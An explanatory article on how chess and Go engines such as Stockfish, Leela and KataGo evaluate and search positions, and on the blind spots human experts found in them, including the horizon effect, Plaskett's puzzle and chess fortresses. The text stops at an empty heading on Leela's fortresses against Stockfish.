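# Blind spots that human experts found in chess and Go engines, and what automated search added

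## How chess and Go engines judge a position

The best chess and Go engines, the computer programs that play these games, have been far stronger than any human for years, but they still misjudge some positions badly. A chess engine may report a winning advantage where a club player can tell that neither side will make progress. A Go engine may rate a large group of stones as safe a few moves before the opponent captures it. Human experts found many such failures by hand before anyone trained a program to look for them.

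Chess engines are now so much stronger than humans that the gap is hard to measure. Chess players use Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score of a match between them. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen as the top human player in December 2026, with 2804 points. The engine Stockfish 18, running on a single processor, had 3612 points in February on the list Schüle (2026) published in *CEGT* for a group of engine testers. Taken at face value, the difference means that Carlsen would score about one point in a hundred games. But engines on such lists play only one another, and their ratings depend heavily on which other engines are included. Stockfish 18 has 4093 points in Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, on a list for Fischer Random chess, where the pieces start in shuffled order. The developers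 of Stockfish say that rating it on the human scale is almost impossible, because a human would first have to draw and win at least a handful of games against it. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero passed human strength in 2017.

### Evaluator and search

An engine has two parts, an evaluator and a search. The evaluator scores a position without looking ahead. The search plays out possible continuations and uses their scores to score the current position.

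The simplest chess evaluator counts material, the pieces each side has left. Beginners learn to value a pawn at 1, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, trace this scale to eighteenth-century Modena. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, builds a material evaluator with small bonuses for pieces near the centre and applies it to a position where White can give checkmate on the next move. It scores the position at −0.55 pawns, a slight edge for Black, whose pieces stand nearer the centre. Looking one ply (one move by one side) ahead is enough to correct the score.

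Klein uses a toy pawn ending to show how an engine scores a position from the positions that can follow it. A score of 10 means that White wins, and 0 means that Black does. White has four moves. After one of them, a pawn push, Black has three replies, and the evaluator gives 10 to each resulting position. After another, a capture, Black has two replies, and both resulting positions get 0. The engine applies a rule called minimax, which assumes that Black picks the reply with the lowest score and White picks the move with the highest. The push therefore scores 10 and the capture 0, so the starting position scores 10.

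Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer while examining fewer positions. Once the first reply to the capture scores 0, the search can skip the second, because White already has a move worth 10. In a three-ply search of the mate-in-one position, this reduced the number of positions Klein's program visited from 46,828 to 9,050.

Search also carries the evaluator's errors back to the root. If the evaluator wrongly gives a 10 to a position that Black cannot avoid, that 10 reaches the root. More search helps when it reaches positions that the evaluator scores correctly, as it often does. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller compared engines with endgame tablebases, which list the exact result of every position with few pieces. Without search, the Leela Chess Zero network chose a move that threw away the win in 1.32% of won positions and the draw in 1.07% of drawn ones.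 The error rate rose to 4.6% in drawn endings of queen against rook. The researchers retested four sets of positions with a search of at most 400 positions, which removed many of the mistakes.

Search helps far less when nothing changes, as in a fortress, where the side with less material holds because the other side cannot make progress. Under the 50-move rule, a player may claim a draw once both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. In a fortress that draw can be a hundred plies away, and a material count gives the same wrong score at every step until then. Stockfish partly corrects this by scaling its score toward zero as the move count nears fifty, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, a wiki article on the engine. The correction comes late, after the players have already shuffled their pieces for dozens of moves.

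### Stockfish

Stockfish is a free chess engine maintained by volunteers. It runs an alpha-beta search to one ply, then two, then three, and so on. A complete search would stall at eight or ten plies, because a typical middlegame position offers twenty to forty moves. Stockfish gets much deeper by dropping unpromising moves early or following them for only a few plies. At depth 50, version 15.1 considers on average about 1.5 moves per ply. Its developers acknowledge that it sometimes overlooks short checkmates that plain minimax would have found at a lower depth. A reported depth of 40 therefore doesn't mean that the engine examined everything within 40 plies.

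This design depends on speed. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 searches more than 500 million positions a second, which leaves very little time to evaluate each one. Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with hand-written rules about chess concepts, which experts devised and testers tuned. On 6 August 2020, the developers added a small neural network called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". NNUE came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It is fast because a typical move changes only part of the calculation. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a gain of more than 80 Elo points. For a time, the engine used the network when material was fairly balanced and the old rules otherwise. The developers deleted the rules in August 2023, when they were about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to the *Syzygy tablebases* page of Stockfish's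 documentation.

Any test on Stockfish therefore needs to specify the version, because a wrong score comes from rules that a programmer can read in Stockfish 11 but from the weights of a neural network in Stockfish 19. The first NNUE networks were trained on scores from a moderately deep search. Version 19, released in September 2026, uses a network trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network, and may have learned some of Leela's misjudgements from those scores.

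### Leela Zero, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo

The second design comes from DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, which played chess and shogi as well as Go. DeepMind did not release the programs, so volunteers rebuilt the method in open-source engines: Leela Zero for Go, Leela Chess Zero ("Leela" below) for chess, and KataGo, a more efficient Go engine by David Wu. All use a larger, slower network than Stockfish's and search far fewer positions.

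The network has two outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability of being the best one, and the value estimates who will win. The network learns both from self-play, in which the program plays against itself, starting with random moves. After each game, the value output learns from the result, and the policy output learns to predict which moves the search explored most. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) reports that KataGo's main run took 19 days and 4.2 million games. Each game gives the value output only one noisy training signal, a win or a loss. Kinds of positions that rarely arise in self-play contribute almost nothing to training.

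The search that goes with this network is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of positions one playout at a time. A playout starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it steps outside, where it adds one new position and has the network evaluate it. At each position on the way down, the program takes the move *m* with the highest value of

$$V(m) + k\,P(m)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(m)}$$

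Here *V(m)* is the average value of all positions searched after the move, from about −1 for a sure loss to +1 for a sure win. *P(m)* is the policy's probability for the move, *n(m)* is the number of playouts the move has received, *N* is the total for all moves in the position, and *k* is a constant, 1.1 in Wu's paper. The first term is higher for moves that have led to good positions in the search, while the second is higher for moves that the policy rates highly and shrinks as a move receives more playouts. When time runs out, the engine normally plays the move with the most playouts.

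If all moves look equally good, the formula distributes playouts roughly in proportion to policy. An unlikely move can get far fewer, because a move without playouts has no average yet, and KataGo gives it the value of the current position minus a penalty of up to 0.2. Suppose the policy gives a move a probability of one in a thousand, and the likely moves all look about as good as the position itself. With Wu's constants, the unlikely move gets its first playout only after the others have had about 35,000. If that playout suggests a position worse by 0.3, the second comes after about 300,000. A move whose strength only shows ten plies later may never get enough playouts to reveal it. Averaging also delays corrections, because a refutation has to outweigh everything the search averaged before, whereas in minimax it changes the score at once.

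In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) tested Leela and Stockfish 14 on Plaskett's puzzle, a composed endgame in which White wins by giving up material and, in the corrected version, forces mate in 30 plies. Leela's policy gave the winning first move 7.4% and another move 15.8%. After searching 60 million positions, Leela had still not found the mate, having spent 92.5% of its effort on the other move and 7.4% on the right one. When the researchers played the first move for it, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million positions. The right move had already received about 4.4 million in the first search, so the low policy alone does not explain the failure. Maharaj and colleagues say the value term also pushed the search away, because White's sacrifice looks losing until the search has found the whole mate. Stockfish 14 found the mate after 24 minutes on an ordinary processor.

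### Reading a score

Chess engines traditionally report scores in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). Positive scores favor White. A score of +3 once meant an advantage worth about a knight. Stockfish now ties its scale to results, so +1.0 means that White has a 50% chance of winning, and 0.0 means an almost certain draw. The developers fitted these odds to games Stockfish played against itself at about a minute a side, so they apply to games between equal engines, not between people.

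Go engines report a win rate, which is the value output converted to a percentage. KataGo also predicts the final margin in points. A single percentage is less clear in chess because games can be drawn. Leela's early networks counted a draw as half a win, so 50% could mean a dead draw or a wild position that either side might win, a difference that matters a good deal when judging a fortress. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that networks from July 2019 on give separate probabilities for win, draw and loss.

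A playout count measures how much an engine searched to reach its judgment. Some programs count "visits", which are nearly the same. With one playout, the engine plays the policy's first choice, so the move reflects the network's contribution without look-ahead. AlphaZero used 800 playouts per move in training. Playouts aren't comparable to Stockfish's positions per second because each playout's evaluation takes much more computation.

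### Groups, liberties and eyes

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A group with one liberty left is in atari. If the opponent fills it, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board.

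An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. The opponent can play there only if it is the group's last liberty (adjacent empty point), because otherwise the stone played would have no liberties. A group with two separate eyes cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. When two groups without two eyes enclose each other, the one with fewer liberties usually dies, so players count the liberties of each. A ladder is a forced diagonal chase in which each attacking move puts the fleeing stones in atari (one liberty left), and a single stone on the far side of the board may decide whether they escape.

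At the end of a Go game, each player scores a point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White receives a bonus, typically 7.5 points, for moving second. Losing a group of forty stones shifts the score difference by about eighty points, more than enough to decide most games. Whether a group survives can depend on widely separated parts of the board, but the networks in these engines work mainly by convolution, which combines each point with its near neighbours, layer after layer. Wu added layers to KataGo that summarise the entire board, arguing that convolution alone makes such information hard or impossible to use.

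### What counts as a blind spot

A blind spot is a recognisable class of positions that a strong engine misjudges and a competent human judges correctly. Leela's failure to solve Plaskett's puzzle doesn't qualify, because the puzzle is also hard for humans. Several grandmasters failed to solve it when James Plaskett showed it at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, before the former world champion Mikhail Tal found the solution.

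In a 2008 game, the engine Rybka, then among the strongest, had more material than the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in a position with locked pawns. Rybka counted the extra material as an advantage, so it avoided a draw by repetition and finally made a bad move, and Nakamura won. Klein presents this as typical of closed positions, which engines of that time evaluated poorly.

This result could have several causes. Rybka's evaluator may have had no general way to account for how a locked position changes a rook's value, which would be a concept gap. Or the search may have been too short to reach the decisive event, which programmers call the horizon effect. A network that learned from self-play could also fail because it rarely met such positions in training, or because its training rewarded something other than the correct verdict. All of these can produce a confident score that a club player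 knows is wrong, so the score alone doesn't show whether a concept is missing.

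## Short search, missing concept and exploitable error

People use "engine weakness" for at least four things. An engine can give a position the wrong score and still play the right moves. It can play a wrong move that a deeper search would correct, or repeat a mistake however long it searches. It can also have a weakness that an opponent can exploit by steering the game there from the normal starting position. These weaknesses can overlap, and the same position can expose different ones in different engines.

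The cases below use chess notation. Letters a to h name the columns from White's left, and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows from White's side. Qe3 means the queen moves to e3, and a move without a capital letter is a pawn move. An x marks a capture, a + marks a check, and three dots after the move number show that Black is moving.

### A wrong score with the right moves

Hans Berliner, a former world champion of correspondence chess, wrote his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), about the limits of the chess programs of his day. The best of them searched about five plies and had hardly improved since 1968. One of his examples is an ending in which White is a pawn ahead and can manoeuvre only the king. White wins by walking the king around the edge of the board to attack two black pawns that no other pawn defends. Berliner adds that the ending would be a draw if each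 side had one more pawn, with the two extra pawns blocking each other on the b-file.

A program that counts material scores both versions as a pawn up for White. That score is wrong in the drawn version, but the error does no harm, because White can move the king back and forth and still reach the draw that best play would have produced.

A wrong score that does no harm in one position can still cause a wrong move several plies earlier. A program often has to choose between several endings, and if it is a pawn ahead in all of them, a material count doesn't distinguish the won endings from the drawn ones. The program may then trade pieces and head for a drawn ending.

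### The horizon effect

Berliner (1973) named the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. Anything the evaluator cannot detect at the point where the search stops does not affect the program's choice of move.

In the simplest case, a program that searches only one ply may capture a defended rook with its queen, because the recapture would come on the second ply. Programmers already had a remedy, quiescence search, which plays out the available captures at the cut-off until the position is quiet and only then counts material. Berliner showed that this remedy is incomplete, because the main search considers all kinds of moves but the quiescence search considers only captures. If the program can delay a threat that begins with a quiet move until the main search has ended, it leaves that threat out of its calculation.

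In *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, Friedel (2020) retells Berliner's main example in modern notation. A black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. If the bishop retreats to b3, another black pawn advances to c4 and traps it. A human sees at once that the bishop is lost.

A program that searches three plies also finds at first that White loses the bishop. After 1.Bb3 c4 and any white move, its quiescence search finds the capture. The program then looks for a better move and finds 1.e5, a pawn move that attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight. Black does better with 1...dxe5, capturing the pawn, and White's reply 2.Bb3 completes the three plies. Black still threatens c4, but the quiescence search ignores that move because it isn't a capture. The program therefore counts White as a pawn down instead of a bishop down, and plays 1.e5.

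One move later the bishop is in the same trouble. The program now finds 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3, which gives up a rook for a bishop to gain the same short delay. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning positions in which they were well ahead into hopeless ones.

He called this the negative horizon effect. In the positive version, a program takes a small gain now because a larger one lies beyond the cut-off. Berliner gives a position in which White has a pawn close to promotion. If White pushes it at once, Black has to give up a knight for it, and White must then checkmate with a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. If White first made two quiet bishop moves, the pawn would promote without Black being able to give up the knight for it. A three-ply search pushes the pawn at once. Berliner thought a somewhat longer search might not help, because the program lacks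 the knowledge that the promotion can wait. Short search and missing knowledge are therefore hard to separate even in the work that defined the horizon effect.

Berliner concluded that merely looking further, which shifts the horizon, could not solve the problem. For example, Greenblatt's 1967 program, the first chess program to attract wide attention, extended its preferred line by two plies to check that the reason for preferring it still held. This exposes a threat that takes one move to carry out, but not one that takes two.

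### Errors that deeper search cures

Berliner was right that a search always leaves something unseen beyond the depth where it stops, but a deep search is often good enough. In a position that Friedel published in 1983, Black wins easily by letting White take a rook. Programs of the time tried to save the rook by putting pawns in the way of White's bishop: 1...f6 2.Bxf6 e5 3.Bxe5 d4 4.Bxd4 c3 5.Bxc3. This loses four pawns and turns a won game into a draw.

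When Friedel returned to the position in 2020, engines took a second or two to find that 1...f5 leads to mate in 14 moves. He wanted his readers to experience the old mistake by playing against an engine on the web page, but he couldn't make the engine weak enough. It won even with a thousandth of a second per move. The old error had disappeared, but engines had gained better evaluators as well as faster searches, so this doesn't test search depth alone.

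A much more famous case is harder to classify. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov resigned the second game after Deep Blue's 45.Ra6, because his queen was under attack and exchanging queens would have left him lost. As The Independent reported, he could have drawn with 45...Qe3. White wins a bishop with 46.Qxd6, and Black answers with a quiet rook move, 46...Re8. Black's queen then either wins a bishop back or gives check after check, which White's king cannot escape.

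In a horizon effect, the program would see the extra bishop but not the endless checks. The moves fit this explanation fairly well. In one line given by The Independent, the first check comes five plies into the defence, and Black is a bishop down throughout. Analysts at the time also had to find a reply to 47.h4, a winning attempt that a computer had suggested. They found 47...h5, which prepares a check on g4 many moves later.

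The defence is less certain to hold than the usual account suggests. A forum thread, *Deep Blue Game 2*, quotes a line in which White's queen retreats to c6, ready to block checks on g2, and White keeps the advantage. The poster doubted the line because the accepted view was that the position is a draw. Kasparov thought that Deep Blue had missed the draw. In a passage quoted in another thread, *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, he called the oversight strange for a machine with such powers of calculation, but "no longer inconceivable" once he knew how many inaccuracies it made.

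The game is weak evidence about how engines fail, because it contains a single position whose correct result people have disputed, and Kasparov missed the defence too.

### Plaskett's puzzle

Plaskett's puzzle, the composed endgame that Leela failed to solve, allows a better test because its solution is known and the researchers recorded the searches. Gijs van Breukelen's original 1970 version contains a mistake that lets Black escape the checkmate, although White still wins. Moving a black knight from g5 to h8 corrects it. Maharaj and colleagues gave Stockfish 14 both versions and Leela the corrected one. Stockfish ran on an ordinary 2.8 GHz processor and reported its five best moves. The winning first move is 1.Nf6+. Negative scores favour Black.

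| Version | Engine | Search | Score of 1.Nf6+ | Best score of another move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Stockfish 14 | depth 30, 1 min 17 s | not in the top five | −2.84 |
| Original | Stockfish 14 | depth 39, 18 min 6 s | +3.99 | −3.16 |
| Corrected | Stockfish 14 | depth 37, 24 min 24 s | mate in 15 moves | −2.97 |
| Corrected | Leela | 60 million positions | −5.60 | −4.67 |

Stockfish evaluated the position as losing for White at depth 30 and winning for White at depth 39. Only the search depth had changed, so deeper search was enough to correct Stockfish's error.

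Stockfish needs a reported depth of 37 to find the mate, even though it is only 30 plies away. The solution begins 1.Nf6+ Kg7 2.Nh5+ Kg6 3.Bc2+, and Black's king then takes the knight on h5. Maharaj and colleagues think that 3.Bc2+ is probably among the moves that Stockfish searches less deeply, because other moves leave White with more material. This only delays the solution, because Stockfish searches this line further each time it raises its overall depth, and some of its rules for discarding moves stop applying beyond a set depth.

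Leela missed the same sacrifice. Maharaj and colleagues printed Leela's predicted line after the correct first move. The line follows the solution for two moves, then promotes a pawn instead of playing 3.Bc2+. So Leela had searched the correct first move but scored it as losing, because it had not found the point of the combination two moves later.

The two engines search positions at very different speeds, so the researchers also checked whether the contest was fair. They used the average speeds from a computer chess final in March 2021, which were about 150 million positions a second for Stockfish and 140,000 for Leela. At those speeds, Stockfish's 1.9 billion positions would take about 13 seconds and Leela's 60 million about seven minutes. By this measure, they had given Leela 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish.

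Once it had the first move, Leela needed 5.5 million positions to find the mate, while Stockfish needed around 500 million. Leela was therefore about 90 times more selective in the lines it searched. But at tournament speeds Stockfish would still finish first, in roughly three seconds to Leela's 40.

Maharaj and colleagues suggest that a broad and efficient search may still be the most robust way to build a chess engine. Their experiment supports that only for positions like this one, where a long forced line starts with moves that look bad. They tested a single puzzle in two nearly identical versions, and did not vary the network or give Leela more time. They call for tests on a large set of chess studies to confirm that Stockfish is the better tool for such problems. They also expect that more self-play, or extra training on forced mates, would improve Leela's result. If so, shortcomings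 in training and search effort would explain Leela's failure without assuming that the network lacks a particular idea.

### Errors that no practical search removes

People often let engines run for longer than seven minutes, so Leela's failure does not show that the error persists at every practical depth. Predictions that engines will never find a combination have become outdated before. Berliner described a 19-ply mating combination, starting with a queen sacrifice, that a former world champion played while facing twenty opponents at once. Berliner argued that a program examining ten moves at every turn could never find it. The arithmetic supported him, since 19 plies with ten moves each give 10<sup>19</sup> lines. Engines got around this by examining fewer moves per turn. In the Plaskett test, Stockfish reached depth 37 with 1.9 billion positions, or about 1.8 moves per ply.

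An error is more likely to last when there is no decisive event ahead for the search to find. A reader who commented on Friedel's article gave an example. White, far behind in material, offers a bishop with check. If Black takes it, White has no legal move and the game is drawn by stalemate. If Black declines, the bishop captures a pawn and then moves back and forth in front of Black's remaining pawns. According to the reader, Black can't win either way, but most engines don't recognise this and play on.

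The comment is a weak test because it doesn't name the engines or say how long they ran. But it shows why extra plies may not help. In Plaskett's puzzle, a deep enough search reaches checkmate, and the static evaluation no longer matters. Here, each further ply only reaches another position where Black has much more material. Similarly, in Berliner's drawn pawn ending, White is a pawn ahead at every depth.

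An engine could still reach the correct score by following a line to a draw by repetition or under the 50-move rule. To rule out anything better for Black, it would also have to examine the alternatives along the way. A person who sees that Black's pieces cannot get past the bishop can skip that calculation.

### Errors that an opponent can bring about

A weakness matters more in practice if an opponent can exploit it. Friedel deliberately exploited one in 1983 in a chess computer called the CC Sensory 9. In his test position, White has a king and a bishop, and Black has a knight on h1 that White can capture at once. Taking the knight loses, because Black's king then goes to help the black pawns. Friedel instead moved his king away with 1.Kf3.

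The computer should have started the same winning king march. But its search showed that White could then come back and take the knight, so it played 1...c4, giving up a pawn to delay that loss beyond its search horizon. After 2.Bxc4 Ke5 3.Bg8 it gave up another pawn with 3...b3, and Friedel got his draw. His method required him to know how the program chose its moves, to set up the position himself, and to run the computer at a low level.

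Nakamura beat Rybka from the normal starting position, in a blitz game on the Internet Chess Club with three minutes for each player and no extra time per move (Copeland, *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*). He chose an opening that invited Rybka to gain space by advancing its pawns, and Rybka kept advancing them until the pawns blocked one another completely.

Nakamura then gave up each of his two rooks for a less valuable piece. This put Rybka ahead on material, but rooks have no open lines in a blocked position, and Rybka could not break through. For a long stretch its score was wrong, but its moves did not harm its position. Then Rybka pushed a pawn to open the position and avoid a draw under the 50-move rule, which Copeland calls a serious error. A program that scored the position as equal would have had no reason to avoid the draw.

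Rybka could still have avoided losing after that mistake. Copeland writes that it missed a chance to set up a fortress when it was extremely short of time. Nakamura then broke through and gave checkmate on move 271. Three minutes for 271 moves is an average of two-thirds of a second per move. The loss therefore had at least two causes, a misjudgement of the blocked position and a very short search near the end, and we can't tell from the result alone how much each contributed.

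Copeland's memories of other games from that period are in some ways better evidence. He watched several masters, including Nakamura, draw against the engine by closing the position. They found the method by trial and error, and it kept working because the engine repeated strategic mistakes from earlier games. Copeland gives no count of failed attempts, but an error that recurs against different opponents is much less likely to be an accident of one position.

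Shogi has a case that would be even clearer if the usual account is correct. In 2015 a professional played the program AWAKE in the Den-o-sen, a contest between professionals and shogi programs. By that account, the professional, Chikara Akutsu, used an already known trap for AWAKE's bishop, and the program's developer resigned after only 21 moves. Such a trap would not require a long struggle or a shortage of time, and anyone who knew the moves could try it, even if they couldn't beat the program in an ordinary game. The result would not show that AWAKE lacked a general concept of a trapped bishop, since it would look the same if the loss lay a few plies beyond the program's search.

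### Four tests

Four questions help to separate these cases. The first is whether more search corrects the error. The answer depends on how much search was tried, so a useful report gives the number of positions searched or the time spent, as well as the depth. It also helps to play moves from the correct line and search again from there, as Maharaj and colleagues did with Leela.

Testers should also check whether the error recurs in slight variants of the position. If moving an irrelevant pawn makes the error disappear, the engine probably miscalculated only that one position. Some variants should have a different correct answer. Berliner's pawn ending is a good model because adding one pair of pawns turns a win into a draw. An engine that scored every such ending as a draw would get the drawn version right without being able to tell the two apart.

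Another useful check is whether independently trained engines make the same error. If only one does, the cause may lie in its network or search settings. Agreement between engines is stronger evidence, but only if they are independent. Stockfish's latest network, trained on Leela's scores, is not independent of Leela. Even independent engines can fail for different reasons. Stockfish and Leela both initially scored Plaskett's puzzle as lost for White, but Stockfish had delayed the key sacrifice, while Leela had spent most of its search on another first move.

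A blind spot can be exploited in a game only if the position can arise against an engine that is playing to win. Plaskett's puzzle and Penrose's position, a composed draw that engines scored as a win, don't show whether this can happen, because their composers placed the pieces. Nakamura needed Rybka to play into an exploitable position move by move. Trained adversaries, programs that learn only to beat one particular engine, need the same from their target when they start from an empty Go board. A composed position can still expose a gap in an engine's evaluation, even if no opponent ever gets the chance to use it.

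## Chess fortresses

A fortress is a position in which one side has more material but cannot win, because the defender's pieces and pawns shut it out. Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, describe the defender's position as impregnable when both sides play their best moves. The attacker would usually win easily with the same material if the pieces stood differently. King and bishop against a lone king is a draw but not a fortress, because a king and bishop can never checkmate a lone king.

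"Impregnable" can be defined exactly using a set of positions in which the attacker is ahead in material and has the move. The set is a fortress if, after every legal move by the attacker, the game is already drawn or the defender has a reply that leads back into the set. The attacker can then never give checkmate, because a checkmated defender would have no reply. The game ends in a draw by repetition or under the 50-move rule. Proving this only requires examining each position in the set once, however long the game lasts.

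People can rule out a win in thousands of positions with a single argument, such as "the king can't leave the corner, and the queen can't give mate alone." A 20-ply search shows only that the attacker cannot win within 20 plies. The attacker's extra material is still on the board at the end of every line, so the evaluator counts it.

Suppose the attacker is *M* pawns ahead, the rest of the evaluation adds or subtracts at most *ε*, and neither side can force a change in material. The attacker can then guarantee a score of at least *M* − *ε*, and the defender can hold it to at most *M* + *ε*, so minimax returns a value in that range at any depth until the search reaches a draw under the rules. Repetition rarely forces an early draw, because an attacker with a queen has many different moves, and a draw by the 50-move rule may be a hundred plies away.

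### Two studies and a 27-hour search

Albillo (1998), in *Chess Tests*, used the term "Never Concept" for what programs lacked. A human can see that something will never happen, but a program has no way to represent this. Programmers had already handled the simplest cases, such as the lone bishop that cannot checkmate. Even these need care, because two knights cannot force mate against a bare king but often can if the defender also has a pawn, so a program that captures the pawn may give up a win. Albillo thought there were far too many such situations to program one by one, or with any useful generality.

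He also doubted that speed would help. A machine that searched 100 plies could find the 50-move draw if the fortress were already on the board. But if the fortress appeared only at the end of a long line, the machine would still count the extra material there and play into the fortress.

He tested this on two studies, composed endgames in which White has to find a draw. In both, White cannot stop a black pawn from promoting to a queen, but can confine Black's king, and the queen cannot win without the king's help.

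In the first, composed by G. Zakhodyakin in 1929, the solution is 1.g5+ Kh7 2.Bf7 c2 3.Kh5 c1=Q 4.g6+ Kh8 5.Kg4, where "=Q" marks promotion to a queen. Black's king is stuck on h8 because White's bishop on f7 guards g8, White's pawn on g6 guards h7, and Black's own pawn occupies g7. The bishop and the g6 pawn protect each other. White draws by moving only the king and keeping it next to the other white pawn, on the f-file.

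The second study (V. Chekhover, 1952) begins 1.Bg4. If Black takes the bishop, White stops the pawn with 2.f3+ and 3.Kf2. If Black promotes with 1...e1=Q, White plays 2.h3, and Black's king on h4 has no moves.

Albillo and his correspondents ran these positions on about a dozen commercial and free programs. The table gives some of the longest searches, with shorter ones for comparison.

| Study | Program | Depth | Time | First move | Score |
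|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Rebel Decade 1.2 | 13 plies | 1 min 10 s | 1.g5+ (draws) | −4.80 |
| 1929 | Rebel Decade 2.0 | 18 plies | 31 min | 1.g5+ (draws) | −4.92 |
| 1929 | Virtual Chess | 20 plies | 6 h 30 min | 1.g5+ (draws) | −5.42 |
| 1952 | Chess Genius 5.0 | 22 plies | 9 h 34 min | 1.h3 (loses) | −6.57 |
| 1952 | Crafty 12.9 | 6 plies | 0.7 s | 1.h3 (loses) | −5.327 |
| 1952 | Crafty 12.9 | 28 plies | 26 h 42 min | 1.h3 (loses) | −5.285 |

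Every program found the right first move in the 1929 study, 1.g5+, but none scored the position as a draw. Albillo's explanation is that they chose the move because it delays the promotion a little. Programs choose moves for the same reason in Berliner's horizon effect, though here the delaying move happened to be correct.

The programs had been lucky so far, but they went wrong when they had to play on. After 1.g5+ Kh7, Crafty 12.7 played 2.Bg4 instead of 2.Bf7 and never built the fortress. By move 8, Black had a forced mate in nine. Chess Genius 1.0 moved its bishop and let Black's king out. Ed Panek, one of Albillo's correspondents, took the newer Chess Genius 5.0 through the correct line until Black's king was locked in, but at depth 15 the program still scored the position as 5.63 pawns in Black's favour.

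Chekhover's study is worse for the programs, because the wrong score leads directly to a losing move. After 1.h3, Black should play 1...g4, which makes it impossible to lock up the king. Crafty's predicted line instead continues 1...e1=Q 2.Bg4, which reaches the same position as the correct 1.Bg4 e1=Q 2.h3. After nearly 27 hours, Crafty's predicted line therefore still led to a drawn fortress that it scored as lost, and it missed 1...g4, the reply that would actually have won for Black. Minimax uses one evaluator for both sides, so if the evaluator cannot distinguish the fortress from a lost position, the search has no basis for choosing White moves that build it or Black moves that prevent it.

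Two composed positions can't show how often this happens in games, and these programs ran on ordinary 1990s computers. But the results show fairly clearly that deeper search made little difference for Crafty, since 22 more plies changed its score by only 0.042 pawns and did not change its move.

### A score that stops changing

Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko, computer scientists in Ljubljana, used this behavior as a test for fortresses. In most won positions, the score rises as a deeper search finds more ways to make progress, but in a fortress it should stop changing beyond some depth. Several different moves should also get nearly the same score, since none of them makes progress.

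One example of a fortress is a game that McShane (2025), in *Man and machine*, identifies as Arshak Petrosian against László Hazai, from a junior tournament in 1970. Hazai, with a bad position as Black, put his queen where a white knight could take it. White took it, and Black's recapture closed the queenside. Black then sealed the kingside with 48...h3 49.gxh3 h4, giving up a pawn to keep White's queen out. White had a queen against a bishop but couldn't win.

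White could have won by not taking the black queen. The trainer Mark Dvoretsky, who included the position in his *Endgame Manual*, gives a slow plan that brings White's king to a4 and the knight to b3, where the knight helps win the pawn on a5. Guid and Bratko report that the leading programs all took the queen. Once the fortress was in place, Rybka's score stayed between −6.80 and −6.74 at every depth from 2 to 20 plies (White was ahead, despite the minus signs), so *ε* in the calculation above was tiny.

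Petrosian also took the queen. A club player can see that the finished fortress holds, but it is much harder to foresee the fortress when deciding whether to win the queen. The comparison between engines and humans is therefore less one-sided than it first looks.

Guid and Bratko then took twelve positions that Dvoretsky had recognised as fortresses. They ran Rybka and another leading engine, Houdini 1.5a, on each position at depths from 2 to 20. In all twelve, both engines' scores stayed practically the same from some depth on. Houdini's scores varied slightly, but much less than scores normally change in a won position. In one of Dvoretsky's simplest fortresses, Rybka's five best moves had almost equal scores from 9 plies onwards.

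All twelve positions were fortresses, however, so the experiment shows that fortresses tend to produce flat scores but not how often flat scores have another cause. Measuring that would have required a comparable set of won positions.

Guid and Bratko themselves describe an ending that the flat-score rule would wrongly classify as a fortress. King and rook against a lone king is an elementary win, but Rybka 2.1c, the top-rated program of 2006, gave every won position in it a score of 4.92 whenever it searched 4 plies or more, unless the search found the checkmate.

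The constant score also made Rybka play worse. The researchers had it play 100 games from positions where White can force mate in 16 moves, against a defender that used tablebases. With a 10-ply search, Rybka failed to win 19 games within the 50-move limit, and its wins took 32 moves on average. Its scores still rose as the game went on when it searched only 2 plies, so it won every game from randomly chosen positions, and in considerably fewer moves. Later versions did not have this problem.

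A score can stay flat because no progress is possible or because the evaluator gives no credit for progress. The score alone doesn't distinguish a fortress from an easy win that the program plays badly.

An engine's score can also stay flat when a breakthrough is available. In another of Dvoretsky's positions, White appears to be shut out, and the scores of the leading moves stay practically the same up to a depth of 20 plies. White wins by giving up two of its last three pawns, with 1.g4 fxg4 2.f5, or 1...hxg4 2.h5. Rybka didn't recommend 1.g4 even at depth 30. When the researchers made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, 1.g4 ranked first from depth 17 onward.

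An engine normally only needs to establish that the other moves are no better than its current best move, so it does little searching on a pawn sacrifice, as with the sacrifice in Plaskett's puzzle.

Guid and Bratko therefore recommend a second step when the score of the best line stops rising. The user should have the engine score every move and look for one whose score keeps climbing, even if that score is still lower than the others. In this example, the score of 1.g4 was already climbing between depths 2 and 10. Scoring every move to depth 12 took less than ten seconds on a 1.83 GHz computer.

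This advice is useful in correspondence chess, where players may have days for a move, and Guid and Bratko recommend it mainly for such uses. It does not prove a draw, because a position where a breakthrough first raises the score at ply 40 would look like a fortress to anyone who stopped the search at ply 20. The rule also depends on how the engine computes its score. Stockfish, for example, scales its score near the 50-move limit, so the score in a fortress can change without either side making progress.

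### Leela's fortresses against Stockfish

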